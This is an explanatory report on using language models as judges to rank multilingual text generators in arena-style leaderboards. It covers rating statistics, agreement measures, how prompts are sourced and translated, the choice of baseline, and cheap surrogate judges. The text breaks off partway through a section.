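# Language models as judges in arena rankings of multilingual text generators

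## What is an arena ranking, and why let a model vote in it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. People choosing between these models want to know which writes better answers, but most requests, such as for a cover letter or an explanation of inflation for a twelve-year-old, have no answer key, so an arena relies on comparisons. Two models answer the same prompt, and a voter picks the better answer. After thousands of these votes, across many prompts and pairs of models, a statistical formula turns the choices into a ranking.

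In the first arenas, people chose between the answers. Since 2023, researchers have often given this task to another language model because it is fast and cheap. The models that write the competing answers are called *generators*, and the model that chooses between them is called the *judge*. This report calls a person's choice a vote and a judge's choice a verdict. There is a fair amount of evidence on how well judges replace human voters in English. It is much less clear how well they do so for answers in Basque, Bengali or Swahili, where a judge may read the language poorly and few people have checked its verdicts.

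### How a vote happens

The best-known arena is a website named Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed generators, picks one, and only then sees the generators' names. After each vote, the site draws a new pair. The anonymity keeps people from voting for a brand. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names appear do not count, and neither do votes in the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves. The ranking depends on many votes because a single vote means little when one visitor cares about tone, another cares about facts, and a third has barely read either answer.

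Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published its first leaderboard on May 3, 2023, using about a week of votes. According to Arena's news pages, the project became a company in 2025, started selling evaluations that September and took its present name in January 2026. On November 22, 2026, its main text ranking held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform, which also ranks image and video generators, had passed 82 million votes by June. The $100M is annualized revenue from evaluations for paying customers, including AI labs.

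The French government runs a public counterpart, compar:IA, which its Ministry of Culture and its digital directorate opened in October 2024. It is free, requires no account and does not pay voters. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same blind comparison, but visitors can also continue the conversation before they decide, react to single messages as well as vote on the whole exchange, and see an estimate of the energy used once the models' names are revealed. By February 7, 2026, the service had gathered over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes (a count that seems to include the reactions to single messages). About 89% of the data is in French, compared with 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used public collection of conversations from Arena's founders.

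As of June 16, 2026, compar:IA ranked 112 models. Its *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026) cautions that the ranking reflects what users like and does not measure factual accuracy. The same is true of any arena that ranks models by user votes, and public arenas have other flaws.

### From votes to ratings

The simplest summary of the votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons a generator wins. Its opponents can be all the other generators or one fixed baseline.

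compar:IA lists three weaknesses of ranking generators by their win rate against all opponents. A generator that has won three contests out of three scores 100% on almost no data. Beating a weak opponent counts as much as beating a strong one. And good generators that mostly face each other end up with win rates near 50%, which does little to show how they rank.
Comparing every generator with a fixed baseline gives them all the same opposition, but most arenas pair their models freely and so need a better measure than the win rate.

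Most of them use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each generator a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A and B are equally strong, A has a 50% probability of winning. As A's lead grows, that probability approaches but never reaches 100%. The difference a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins.

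The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer finds the values that make the votes cast most probable, which means maximising the sum, over all votes, of log P(winner beats loser). This is ordinary logistic regression, and *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes its ratings as regression coefficients for predicting wins. Each vote is a row of data with +1 in one generator's column, −1 in the other's and zeros elsewhere, and the outcome is which of the two won. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the analyst has to fix one generator's strength, or the average strength, at an arbitrary value.

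Arenas then convert the strengths to Elo points, the unit used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The conversion multiplies each strength by 400/ln(10), about 173.7, and adds a constant to put the scores in the usual range.

Suppose generator A beats B in 60 votes of 100, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds in each match are 1.5, so each difference in strength is ln(1.5) = 0.405, or about 70 Elo points, and A leads C by about 141 points. The odds multiply to 2.25, so the model predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time, even with no votes between the two. A large arena could hardly work without such indirect estimates. Arena's 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, and many will never be compared directly because old models retire before new ones arrive.

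The ranking assumes that all the generators can be placed on a single scale of strength. Suppose A and C meet and split their 100 votes evenly. No three strengths can reproduce 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 50% for A over C, so the fitted strengths are a compromise. The gaps between A and B and between B and C each shrink from 70 points to about 23, and the predicted win rate for A against C drops to 57%. If A is better at code and C at poetry, the ranking hides that difference.

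The first leaderboard of Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings, which are updated after every contest, as in chess. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that such running scores never settle on the models' true strengths, whereas a fit to all the votes at once does, if true strengths exist. Arena had already switched to such a fit, the Bradley–Terry model, in December 2023. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) describes a test of several rating systems on held-out votes. The researchers found Bradley–Terry accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and preferred Glicko, a system used in e-sports. LMArena, as the company was then known, later released ranking code that includes a reweighting step for models with fewer contests.

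Every rating also has a margin of error, often larger than newcomers expect. With 100 votes, a 60% win rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The 70-point Elo gap between A and B is then uncertain by about 70 points either way, which makes it barely distinguishable from no gap. Since November 2025, Arena has printed a *rank spread* beside each rank, showing the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose error intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is the total number of models minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own. Small leads also call for caution. Gemini 4 Carbon, first on Arena's text ranking in late November 2026, led the runner-up by 7 points, which gives it an expected win rate of 51%.

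### Agreement on rankings and agreement on verdicts

If a model judge replaces human voters, someone has to check its results against theirs, for example by comparing the two final rankings.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking the order of each pair of generators. Say people rank four generators A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1. Spearman correlation uses the squared differences between each generator's two ranks, so one large misplacement counts more heavily. For the swap of B and C it is 0.8. If the judge instead moved D from last place to first, tau would be 0 and Spearman −0.2.

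The other way is to compare the voters contest by contest, and this is the job of kappa. Raw agreement flatters a judge, since two people tossing coins agree half the time. Kappa subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80 of 100 contests, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Chance would give 50 agreements, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If both pick the left-hand answer 80 times in 100, chance would give 68 agreements, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters; Fleiss' kappa extends it to several.

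Kappa measures agreement on single verdicts, while tau and Spearman measure agreement between whole rankings, and a judge can score very differently on the two. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source toolkit for running judges, compared nine prompted judges with human votes on English prompts from Arena, using the 20 models with the most contests. Kappa was between 0.11 and 0.17, not far above chance. Spearman was between 0.67 and 0.78, though with only 20 models the intervals are very wide (0.28 to 0.87 for one judge).

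Weak verdicts can still produce a decent ranking. Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of contests, and a judge matches the human vote only 60% of the time, no matter which generator wrote the winning answer. The judge's kappa is about 0.19, and it picks A in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of contests. A hundred verdicts would hardly reveal that lead, but ten thousand would, and A would correctly rank above B, though by a much smaller margin than among people.

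A judge might instead agree with people on everything except that it turns one in six of A's wins into losses, perhaps because B writes longer answers. Its kappa would be 0.8, which looks very good. Yet A and B would tie however many verdicts were collected, because more verdicts average out random error but not a bias towards one generator. So a high kappa doesn't guarantee a good ranking, nor does a low kappa rule one out.

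### Where the model as voter came from

The idea of letting a model vote came from the group behind Chatbot Arena, in the same year. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and asked strong language models to choose between chatbots' answers. They coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for this. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of later work. Zheng and colleagues also found that model judges have biases, such as one towards longer answers.

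The test was in English and is now out of date. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 ranks 307th of 427 in Arena's November 2026 ranking. The 80% figure does not carry over to present-day comparisons. With evenly split votes, it would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6, several times what Lushtaku and colleagues measured in 2026 with far newer judges. This is probably because the comparisons have got harder, rather than because judges have got worse: the generators in the newer test are strong and close in quality, so people and judges often have to choose between two good answers, and people's own choices are noisy.

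### Why the temptation is greatest outside English

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect in any language. Lushtaku and colleagues note that this makes them impractical early in a model's development, or for tracking quality across many languages and tasks. Languages other than English also have few voters.

Even French has too few votes to rank models precisely. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 52,096 votes in its French table on December 21, 2025, spread over 178 models. The model in first place had 179 votes and a margin of plus or minus 47 points, so its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 38. In the table for all languages, a model near the top with 20,779 votes has a margin of 5 points and a rank spread of 1 to 3. Margins shrink only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving a margin takes four times as many votes.

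French is well supplied with training data by world standards, but a *low-resource language* has little text and labelled data for training models. Basque, for example, is about 1,000 times smaller than English in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran a Basque arena and described it as the largest human evaluation for such a language up to then. Over 14 days, about 1,680 speakers gave 12,890 preferences, fewer than eight per person. Voters had to assess the quality of the Basque separately from the content, because some models did not write it fluently. The organisers offered prizes to keep people voting, but these attracted cheats who clicked through as many contests as they could, and the team had to find and ban them.

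The judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested cost between $0.25 and $4.16 per 1,000 verdicts. At those prices, 12,890 verdicts would cost between $3 and $54. The prices are for English, and Basque might cost somewhat more, but the total would still be low.

The number of votes needed grows with the number of languages. In one language, fifty generators with 500 votes each need 12,500 votes, since each vote counts for two generators. Going by the French table, this would give a margin of about 30 points. Twenty languages would need 250,000 votes, about as many as compar:IA gathered in its first sixteen months with government backing. Termignon and colleagues aim for tens of thousands of votes in each language they add, starting with Danish. New generators also appear every few weeks, and each needs votes in every language.

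Some tasks also take more work to judge than casual chat. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a document collection and the generator has to answer from them. To vote fairly on such an answer, a person should read the passages and check the claims against them, and few volunteers seem likely to do that for long.

The case for a model judge is therefore strongest in languages whose speakers are hardest to recruit. But models are also least proficient in those languages, and the same survey cites evidence that their verdicts are least consistent there. In the main archive of language technology papers, the survey found 650 that mention language models as judges, but only 33 of them used one to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings.

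## How is a multilingual arena built without human voters?

A language model judge can replace the voters in a public arena, but those voters also supply the prompts. Without them, the builders have to decide where to get prompts, what to show the judge, which answers to compare and how to turn the verdicts into a ranking.

*MIRAGE-BENCH* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024) ranked 19 generators on retrieval-augmented generation in 18 languages, from English and Arabic to Telugu and Yoruba. The judge was GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The generators and the judge are now out of date, but anyone building such an arena today faces the same choices. m-ArenaHard instead uses prompts machine-translated from English, while in zero-shot benchmarking a language model both writes the prompts and judges the answers.

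### Where the prompts come from

Thakur and colleagues took the questions for MIRAGE-Bench from MIRACL, a data set for testing search engines. Native speakers wrote the questions in their own languages, and annotators marked which passages of that language's Wikipedia were relevant to each one. MIRAGE-Bench uses 11,195 of these questions for evaluation. The number varies a lot by language. Yoruba has 119 and Arabic has 1,501, which the team cut from 2,896.

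The generator gets about ten passages with each question. In English, an average of 2.8 are relevant and 7.7 are irrelevant. The team dropped questions that had no irrelevant passages, because picking out the useful evidence is part of the task. Only 78 Telugu questions passed this filter, so the team added 72 easier ones. All generators get the same passages, so the arena tests how well they write an answer from given evidence, not whether a search system would have found that evidence.

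Few languages have anything like MIRACL, so translation is the usual substitute. In 2024, Dang and colleagues built m-ArenaHard from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Chatbot Arena conversations. They used Google Translate to cover 23 languages. According to Lushtaku and colleagues, a second version with 498 prompts followed in 2025.

Translation has the advantage of giving every language the same prompts. MIRAGE-Bench has different questions in Telugu and Chinese, so when a generator does well in one and badly in the other, the questions may explain part of the gap. However, translated prompts still reflect what English-speaking users wanted to know. Translation also leaves traces, such as odd word choices, that some generators may handle better than others.

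Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, measured the effect of the traces that translation leaves in prompts. They took 250 human-written prompts in each of five languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish) and translated them into another language and back, which gave them an original and a translated version of each prompt in the same language. Two small generators, Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, answered both versions, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

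On the original prompts, Aya's win rate was 0.18 higher than Gemma's. Kreutzer and colleagues report that translating the prompts raised this lead to 0.32 on average, but in their breakdown of four translators, only Aya Expanse 32B, a larger relative of the Aya generator, raised it that much, adding 0.14. Command A added 0.05, the translation model NLLB 0.06 and Google Translate 0.02. Translation quality can't fully explain the difference, because NLLB's translations scored lowest for quality but changed the lead much less than Aya Expanse's did. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the Aya generator handled translated text better because it was trained on a lot of it. Having prompts translated by a model from its own family may also have helped.

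This is mildly reassuring for m-ArenaHard, which used the translator that did the least damage and had its prompts translated once rather than twice. But the experiment covers only one pair of generators in five languages with plenty of training data, and translations into low-resource languages are likely to be worse. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, which describes test sets translated into 198 languages, concludes that machine translation is not yet fully reliable for evaluation. It also finds that the languages in current multilingual test sets make models look better at low-resource languages than they are, so leaving out a language because its translations are poor can distort an evaluation too.

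The mix of topics also affects the results, whatever the language. Kreutzer and colleagues broke down m-ArenaHard results for two models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in English, German, French and Chinese. Aya won in every category except maths, machine learning and puzzles, where Qwen was clearly ahead. Qwen also tended to win on long prompts. A prompt set with more maths could have reversed the overall result.

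Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used no human-written prompts in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*. They wrote a template with slots for topic, subtopic, difficulty, style, length, and the background and language proficiency of an imagined user. In English, the slots allow 9,832,320 combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, used the template to write 500 prompts each in English, Chinese, French and Korean. The English set cost about $5, compared with $500 for Arena-Hard.

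To test the value of human prompts, Pombal and colleagues used the same judge on prompts written by Claude and on m-ArenaHard's human prompts. They then counted how many pairs of generators came out in the same order as on Chatbot Arena. Claude's prompts matched 86% of pairs in English, 84% in Chinese and 85% in Korean, compared with 90%, 90% and 92% for m-ArenaHard's. In French, Claude's prompts did better, 85% to 83%, but with 12 generators that is a difference of one pair in 66. The comparison favours m-ArenaHard, because its prompts originally came from Chatbot Arena. The loss of agreement in three languages seems modest for prompts that cost almost nothing. But the model has to write natural prompts in the language being tested, and all four of these languages are easy for it.

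### What the judge sees

For each MIRAGE-Bench verdict, GPT-4o receives the question, the passages and two answers, but not the annotators' labels showing which passages are relevant. Its instructions are to consider correctness, helpfulness, completeness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to count details only if they help to answer the question. GPT-4o explains its reasoning and then chooses answer A, answer B or a tie.

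Judges often favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. Thakur and colleagues put the two answers in random order, which should cancel out this preference over many verdicts. They also instruct GPT-4o to ignore order and length, though it may not do so.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes Arena-Hard's more elaborate procedure. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares a generator's answer with that of a fixed baseline and rates its preference on a five-point scale. It makes the comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. This removes the position effect from each comparison, whereas random order only averages it out, but it doubles the number of verdicts needed.

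Thakur and colleagues had the judge compare answers in pairs after trying two alternatives. Scoring each answer on its own requires far fewer judgements, only 19 per question for 19 generators, but the scores hardly separated the generators, with 16 of 18 getting 4 out of 5. They also showed the judge all the answers at once and asked for a complete ranking, but it had trouble putting 19 generators in the right order.

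They describe the evidence against single scores as anecdotal, however, and Pombal and colleagues found that single scores ranked generators about as well as pairwise comparison did. In their method, zero-shot benchmarking, the judge scores each answer on a six-point scale, and a generator's rank depends on its average over 500 prompts. The two findings are easier to reconcile if single scores contain small differences that show up only in a long average. Two generators that usually get a 4 will tie on most questions, but over 500 questions the one that gets a 5 slightly more often will come out ahead. The quality of the judge also matters. On the English prompts that Claude wrote, Claude as judge put 85% of pairs in Chatbot Arena's order, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model.

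### The price of comparing every pair

The 19 generators form 171 pairs, and GPT-4o compared every pair on each question it judged. Thakur and colleagues put the cost at $5 to $10 per question, or about three to six cents per comparison. They could not afford this for all 11,195 questions, so GPT-4o judged 100 in each language, 1,800 in total. To rank the generators on the full collection, they trained a small statistical model to imitate GPT-4o's ranking.

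Most of the cost comes from comparing every pair of generators. Using one of the 19 generators as a baseline for the others would have required 18 verdicts per question. At the same price per verdict, the costs would be as follows.

| Comparisons | Questions | Verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,800 | 307,800 | $9,000–18,000 |
| Every pair | 11,195 | 1,914,345 | $56,000–112,000 |
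| One baseline | 1,800 | 32,400 | $950–1,900 |
| One baseline | 11,195 | 201,510 | $5,900–11,800 |

If the team had compared each generator only with a single baseline, it could have judged every question in the collection with fewer verdicts than it used to judge every pair of generators on 1,800 questions. The difference grows with the number of generators. Doubling that number would raise the pairs per question to 703, about four times as many, while the baseline design would need 37 verdicts per question, only about twice as many.

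Thakur and colleagues tried to get by with fewer judgments, either by using 20 or 50 questions instead of 100 or by judging only some of the pairs. Both changes made the rankings less accurate, so they kept all the pairs and all 100 questions. A hundred questions make up most of the Yoruba set but only 7% of the Arabic set.

Prices have since dropped. MIRAGE-Bench's verdicts cost $29 to $58 per thousand, while those from the judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested in 2026 cost at most $4.16. Some of that difference is due to prompt length, since MIRAGE-Bench's prompts include about ten passages in addition to the answers. Even so, cost is a weaker reason to avoid a full comparison than it was in 2024.

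### From verdicts to a leaderboard

In each language the judging produced 17,100 verdicts. Thakur and colleagues converted these into strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, as public arenas do with votes. They estimated the margins of error with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as the whole population and draws from it repeatedly. In each of 200 rounds, they drew 100 questions at random from the 100 judged ones, so that some questions appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted the strengths to the verdicts on those questions. A generator's published strength is the average of its 200 estimates, given with the range that contains the middle 95% of them.

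Redrawing whole questions rather than single verdicts makes sense because a generator that misreads a question may lose all 18 of its comparisons on it, and those losses are not independent evidence. Most of the resulting intervals extend 0.2 to 0.3 either way, or about 35 to 50 Elo points. They measure how much the ranking depends on which questions GPT-4o happened to judge, but they can't reveal a bias in GPT-4o itself, because that bias would be present in every round.

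In English, GPT-4o had a strength of 2.31, and Meta's Llama-3 70B, in third place, had 1.08. That difference means GPT-4o would beat Llama about 77% of the time. The older GPT-4, at 2.24, was too close to GPT-4o to tell which was stronger. These two OpenAI models took the first two places in at least 16 of the 18 languages, but in Finnish, Llama-3 70B finished just ahead of GPT-4. The published scores for Thai and Yoruba are identical, so one of the two lists is probably a misprint. GPT-4o judged its own answers here, which may have helped it.

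Thakur and colleagues describe the rankings as usually stable across languages. This holds for the top ranks, but some lower-ranked generators change position considerably from one language to another. The table gives the ranks of six of the 19 generators in six of the languages.

| Generator | English | Arabic | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
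| Llama-3 70B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Command R (35B) | 8 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 14 | 13 | 8 | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 16 | 12 | 19 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Google's Gemma 1.1 7B is fourth in Telugu and last in Chinese. Cohere's Command R is fifth in Arabic and Chinese but 13th in Bengali and 14th in Swahili. The choice of questions can't explain shifts this large. In Telugu, for example, Gemma leads Command R by 1.45, several times the margin of error.

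Command R's list of officially supported languages is a poor guide to how well it will do. The list omits Bengali and Swahili, which would explain its low ranks there, but it also omits Hindi and Indonesian, where Command R came fifth. GPT-4o may also read Telugu or Swahili less well and reward the wrong qualities in those languages. Only native speakers could settle that, and Thakur and colleagues collected no human votes.

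### What a fixed baseline costs in accuracy

m-ArenaHard and many English benchmarks use a baseline because it saves so much money. This approach assumes that a judge's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to the baseline and the baseline to B, it would also prefer A to B.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the assumption that a judge's preferences are transitive, using AlpacaEval, an English benchmark with a fixed baseline. A judge breaks this assumption if, for example, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo did so on 4% of prompts when the three generators were far apart in quality and on 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of the gap in quality. Answer order was part of the cause. On most prompts, swapping the order changed at least one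 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences among the three generators. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes non-transitive even when order made no difference, which suggests that it weighed different qualities in different pairs.

Over a whole benchmark, there were no longer any circles in which three generators beat each other in turn, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their contests against each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Differences of this size are enough to change the order of closely matched generators. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 generators 20 times, using each as the baseline once, and only four kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the generators had the same rank in any two of the rankings.

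Much of this movement must be between neighbours. When Xu and colleagues compared every pair of generators instead of comparing each one with AlpacaEval's baseline, Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.82 to 0.86, with both figures corrected for answer length. With 20 generators, that means four more of the 190 pairs are in the same order as in Chatbot Arena. They also tested a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. It compares a new generator first with one in the middle of the table, then with stronger or weaker ones depending on the results. On a leaderboard of 20, a new generator would be compared with about five others instead of 19, and the resulting ranking was almost as good as with every pair.

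A badly chosen baseline does more harm. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five open judges compare every pair of 22 generators on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, for a total of 866,250 verdicts. From these they could work out how each judge would rank the generators with any of the 22 as the baseline, or "anchor". Switching from the best baseline to the worst lowered Kendall's tau with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The largest drop was from 0.51 to 0.20, which means the judge and the human voters disagreed on about 40% of pairs instead of 25%. Replacing the best of the five judges with the worst lowered tau by 0.18, so choosing a baseline deserves at least as much care as choosing a judge.

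The strongest and the weakest generators made the worst baselines. If the baseline beats both X and Y on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of the two is better. Suppose there are 20 other generators. A baseline that beats ten of them and loses to ten separates 10 × 10 = 100 of their 190 pairs, while one that beats 18 and loses to two separates only 36. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other generator on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so two thirds of the money spent on comparing them with it yielded almost no information. Yet builders often choose a very strong or a very weak model as the baseline because it looks like a natural reference point.

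A benchmark needs more prompts when some of them don't separate the generators being compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts give an 80% chance of detecting that one generator is better than another. If the better one wins 55% of the prompts on which the two differ, the test needs 617 such prompts. Even with the most informative baseline, only 61% of prompts separated the average pair, so the total rises to 1,012. With o3 as the baseline, the share was 45% and the total is 1,372. If the better generator instead wins 60% of the prompts on which the two differ, the totals are 251 and 341.

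By this estimate, m-ArenaHard's 500 or so prompts per language are enough to detect the larger gap but not the smaller one. The number of prompts needed also varies by language. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on m-ArenaHard, the difference in win rates ranged from −0.21 in English, where Qwen won, to 0.93 in Hebrew. A few prompts were enough to show that Aya was better in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough to show which model was better in Chinese.

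Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a mid-ranked generator as the baseline. Finding one takes little work, since ten prompts and a handful of generators gave a good idea of how informative each candidate would be. They add that the baseline needs replacing from time to time, because the middle of the ranking shifts as better models arrive.

A mid-ranked baseline is harder to choose for several languages at once, because a generator can rank in the middle in one language and near the top or bottom in another. On GPT-4o's own leaderboard in MIRAGE-Bench, Gemma 1.1 7B came ninth of 19 in Bengali, where it would have been a sensible baseline, but last in Chinese, where it would have been a terrible one. Llama-3 70B would have been too strong in nearly every language. An arena that uses one baseline for 23 languages will therefore probably measure generators much less precisely in some languages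 than in others, even with the same number of prompts in each. Separate baselines would fix this, but a 60% win rate in Hindi would then no longer mean the same as a 60% win rate in Greek.

How much a ranking depends on its baseline also varies with the generators being compared. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for Lao, includes an arena-style test with 500 prompts. Switching its baseline to Claude Opus 4.1 changed the win rates, but the order of the generators stayed largely the same. This would be expected if the generators differ a lot in how well they write Lao.

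### When the judge is withdrawn

MIRAGE-Bench used GPT-4o as its judge, as did Kreutzer and colleagues for m-ArenaHard. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring the model. Anyone who has its past judgments can still refit the rankings, but once the model is gone, nobody can add a new generator using the same judge.

Using a different judge for a new generator's contests can distort an arena's ranking. If the new judge picks long answers more often than GPT-4o did, and the new generator writes long answers, the Bradley–Terry fit to the combined verdicts will credit the generator with strength that comes from the change of judge. Earlier generators that also write long answers did not get this advantage. The choice of judge affected results on m-ArenaHard, where Kreutzer and colleagues got different win rates for the same two generators when they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instead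 of GPT-4o.

The clean way to replace the judge is to have the new one redo every verdict, which for MIRAGE-Bench means 307,800 of them. At the prices Lushtaku and colleagues report, this would cost between about $80 and $1,300, and perhaps several times more because the passages are long. Most research groups can afford that, but it produces a new ranking whose results can't be compared directly with the old one's. Having the new judge redo a sample of the old contests first would at least show how far its verdicts differ from GPT-4o's.

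Losing the baseline model is less serious, because its answers to the prompts are already saved and new generators can still be compared against them.

Lushtaku and colleagues argue for judges with open weights, meaning models that anyone can download and keep. Once a research group has stored a copy, the company that made it can't withdraw or quietly update that copy. In Lushtaku and colleagues' English tests, the best open judge matched human votes as closely as the best closed judge did. The small statistical model that Thakur and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's verdicts is also protected from changes to a company's model, since it can rank a new generator without more verdicts from GPT-4o.

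## Can a cheap statistical model reproduce the judge's ranking?

Thakur and colleagues trained a small statistical model on GPT-4o's verdicts and call it a *surrogate judge*. It uses easily computed measurements of a generator's answers to predict the strength that GPT-4o's verdicts would give that generator. It trains in minutes, and they write that it can also reliably rank newly released generators. The surrogate comes close to GPT-4o's ranking of the generators it trained on, but the evidence on new generators is much weaker.

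### What the surrogate measures

The surrogate uses eleven measurements, which fall into seven groups.

| Group | What it measures | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answer language | Probability that the answer is in the question's language; probability that it is in English | A language-identification program |
| Citation quality | Share of the relevant passages that the answer cites; share of its citations that are relevant, with early ones counting more | MIRACL's human labels |
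| Support | Probability that the cited passage implies the sentence citing it; probability that it neither implies nor contradicts it | A small multilingual inference model |
| Reranker score | How well the cited passages match the question | A model built to sort search results |
| Word overlap | Words and phrases shared with GPT-4's answer, by two standard formulas (BLEU and ROUGE-L) | Text matching |
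| Scored overlap | Agreement with GPT-4's answer, from 1 to 5 | Llama-3 8B |
| Scored fluency | Quality of the writing, from 1 to 5 | Llama-3 8B |

Three of the eleven compare an answer with GPT-4's, because MIRAGE-Bench has no answers written by people. GPT-4 is also one of the 19 generators, so it presumably scores close to full marks when compared with itself, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias. The comparison will also become less useful as generators improve, because a newer one that gets right what GPT-4 got wrong will lose points for the difference.

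Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, supplies two of the scores. Meta tuned it to follow instructions in English only, but here it rates the fluency of answers in Telugu and Yoruba. Its instructions for scoring fluency also include checking whether the answer covers the main points, so that score is partly a judgement of overall quality, and the surrogate in effect includes a small language model acting as a judge.

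### From measurements to a strength

In each language, every generator has one row of data with its eleven measurements and its Bradley–Terry strength from GPT-4o's verdicts. Thakur and colleagues fit a *random forest*, a collection of many decision trees, to these rows. Each tree uses a different random resample of the rows and divides the generators by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average fluency is above 4, until only a few remain in each group. To predict another generator's strength, the tree applies the same tests to it and averages the strengths of the training generators in the group where it lands. The forest then averages the trees' predictions.

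Suppose generator X averages 3.9 for scored overlap, 4.2 for fluency and 0.38 on ROUGE-L, and cites 70% of the relevant passages. One tree groups it with generators that have an overlap score above 3.5 and cite more than 60% of the relevant passages. The two training generators in that group have strengths of 1.1 and 0.7, so the tree predicts their average, 0.9. A second tree starts with ROUGE-L and groups X with three generators at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so it predicts 0.3. A third uses fluency and groups X with a single generator at 1.2. The average of the three predictions is 0.8, which would give X a 69% chance of beating a generator of strength 0. A real forest usually averages a hundred or more trees in the same way.

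A random forest predicts a generator's strength by averaging strengths from its training data, so its prediction can never exceed the highest strength in that data. If the highest is 1.2, the forest can predict at most 1.2 for a new generator, even if that generator would beat every other one on every question.

Thakur and colleagues train a new forest in each of the 200 bootstrap rounds behind GPT-4o's leaderboard:

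1. Take the strengths fitted in that round.
2. Set two generators aside and fit a forest to the other 17.
3. Predict the strengths of the two generators left out and compare them with the strengths from step 1.
4. Save the strengths, the forest and a score for the accuracy of the predictions.

The spread of the 200 scores shows how much the accuracy depends on the choice of questions. For the final leaderboard, the team takes the measurements on every question in the language, not just the judged ones, and sorts the generators by predicted strength.

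### How closely it matches GPT-4o

Kendall's tau between the surrogate's ranking and GPT-4o's averages 0.909 over the 18 languages. With 19 generators, that means the two rankings order about 8 of the 171 pairs differently. Tau is lowest in German, at 0.825 (15 pairs), and highest in Swahili, at 0.958 (about 4 pairs).

English and Russian are also near the bottom, at 0.835 and 0.849, which is odd for languages with so much training data. Close contests are probably part of the reason in English. The generators ranked 5th to 15th are within 0.70 of each other in strength, so small errors can easily reorder them, while in Swahili the same places cover a range of 2.08. This doesn't explain the Russian result, because the generators there are nearly as spread out as the Swahili ones.

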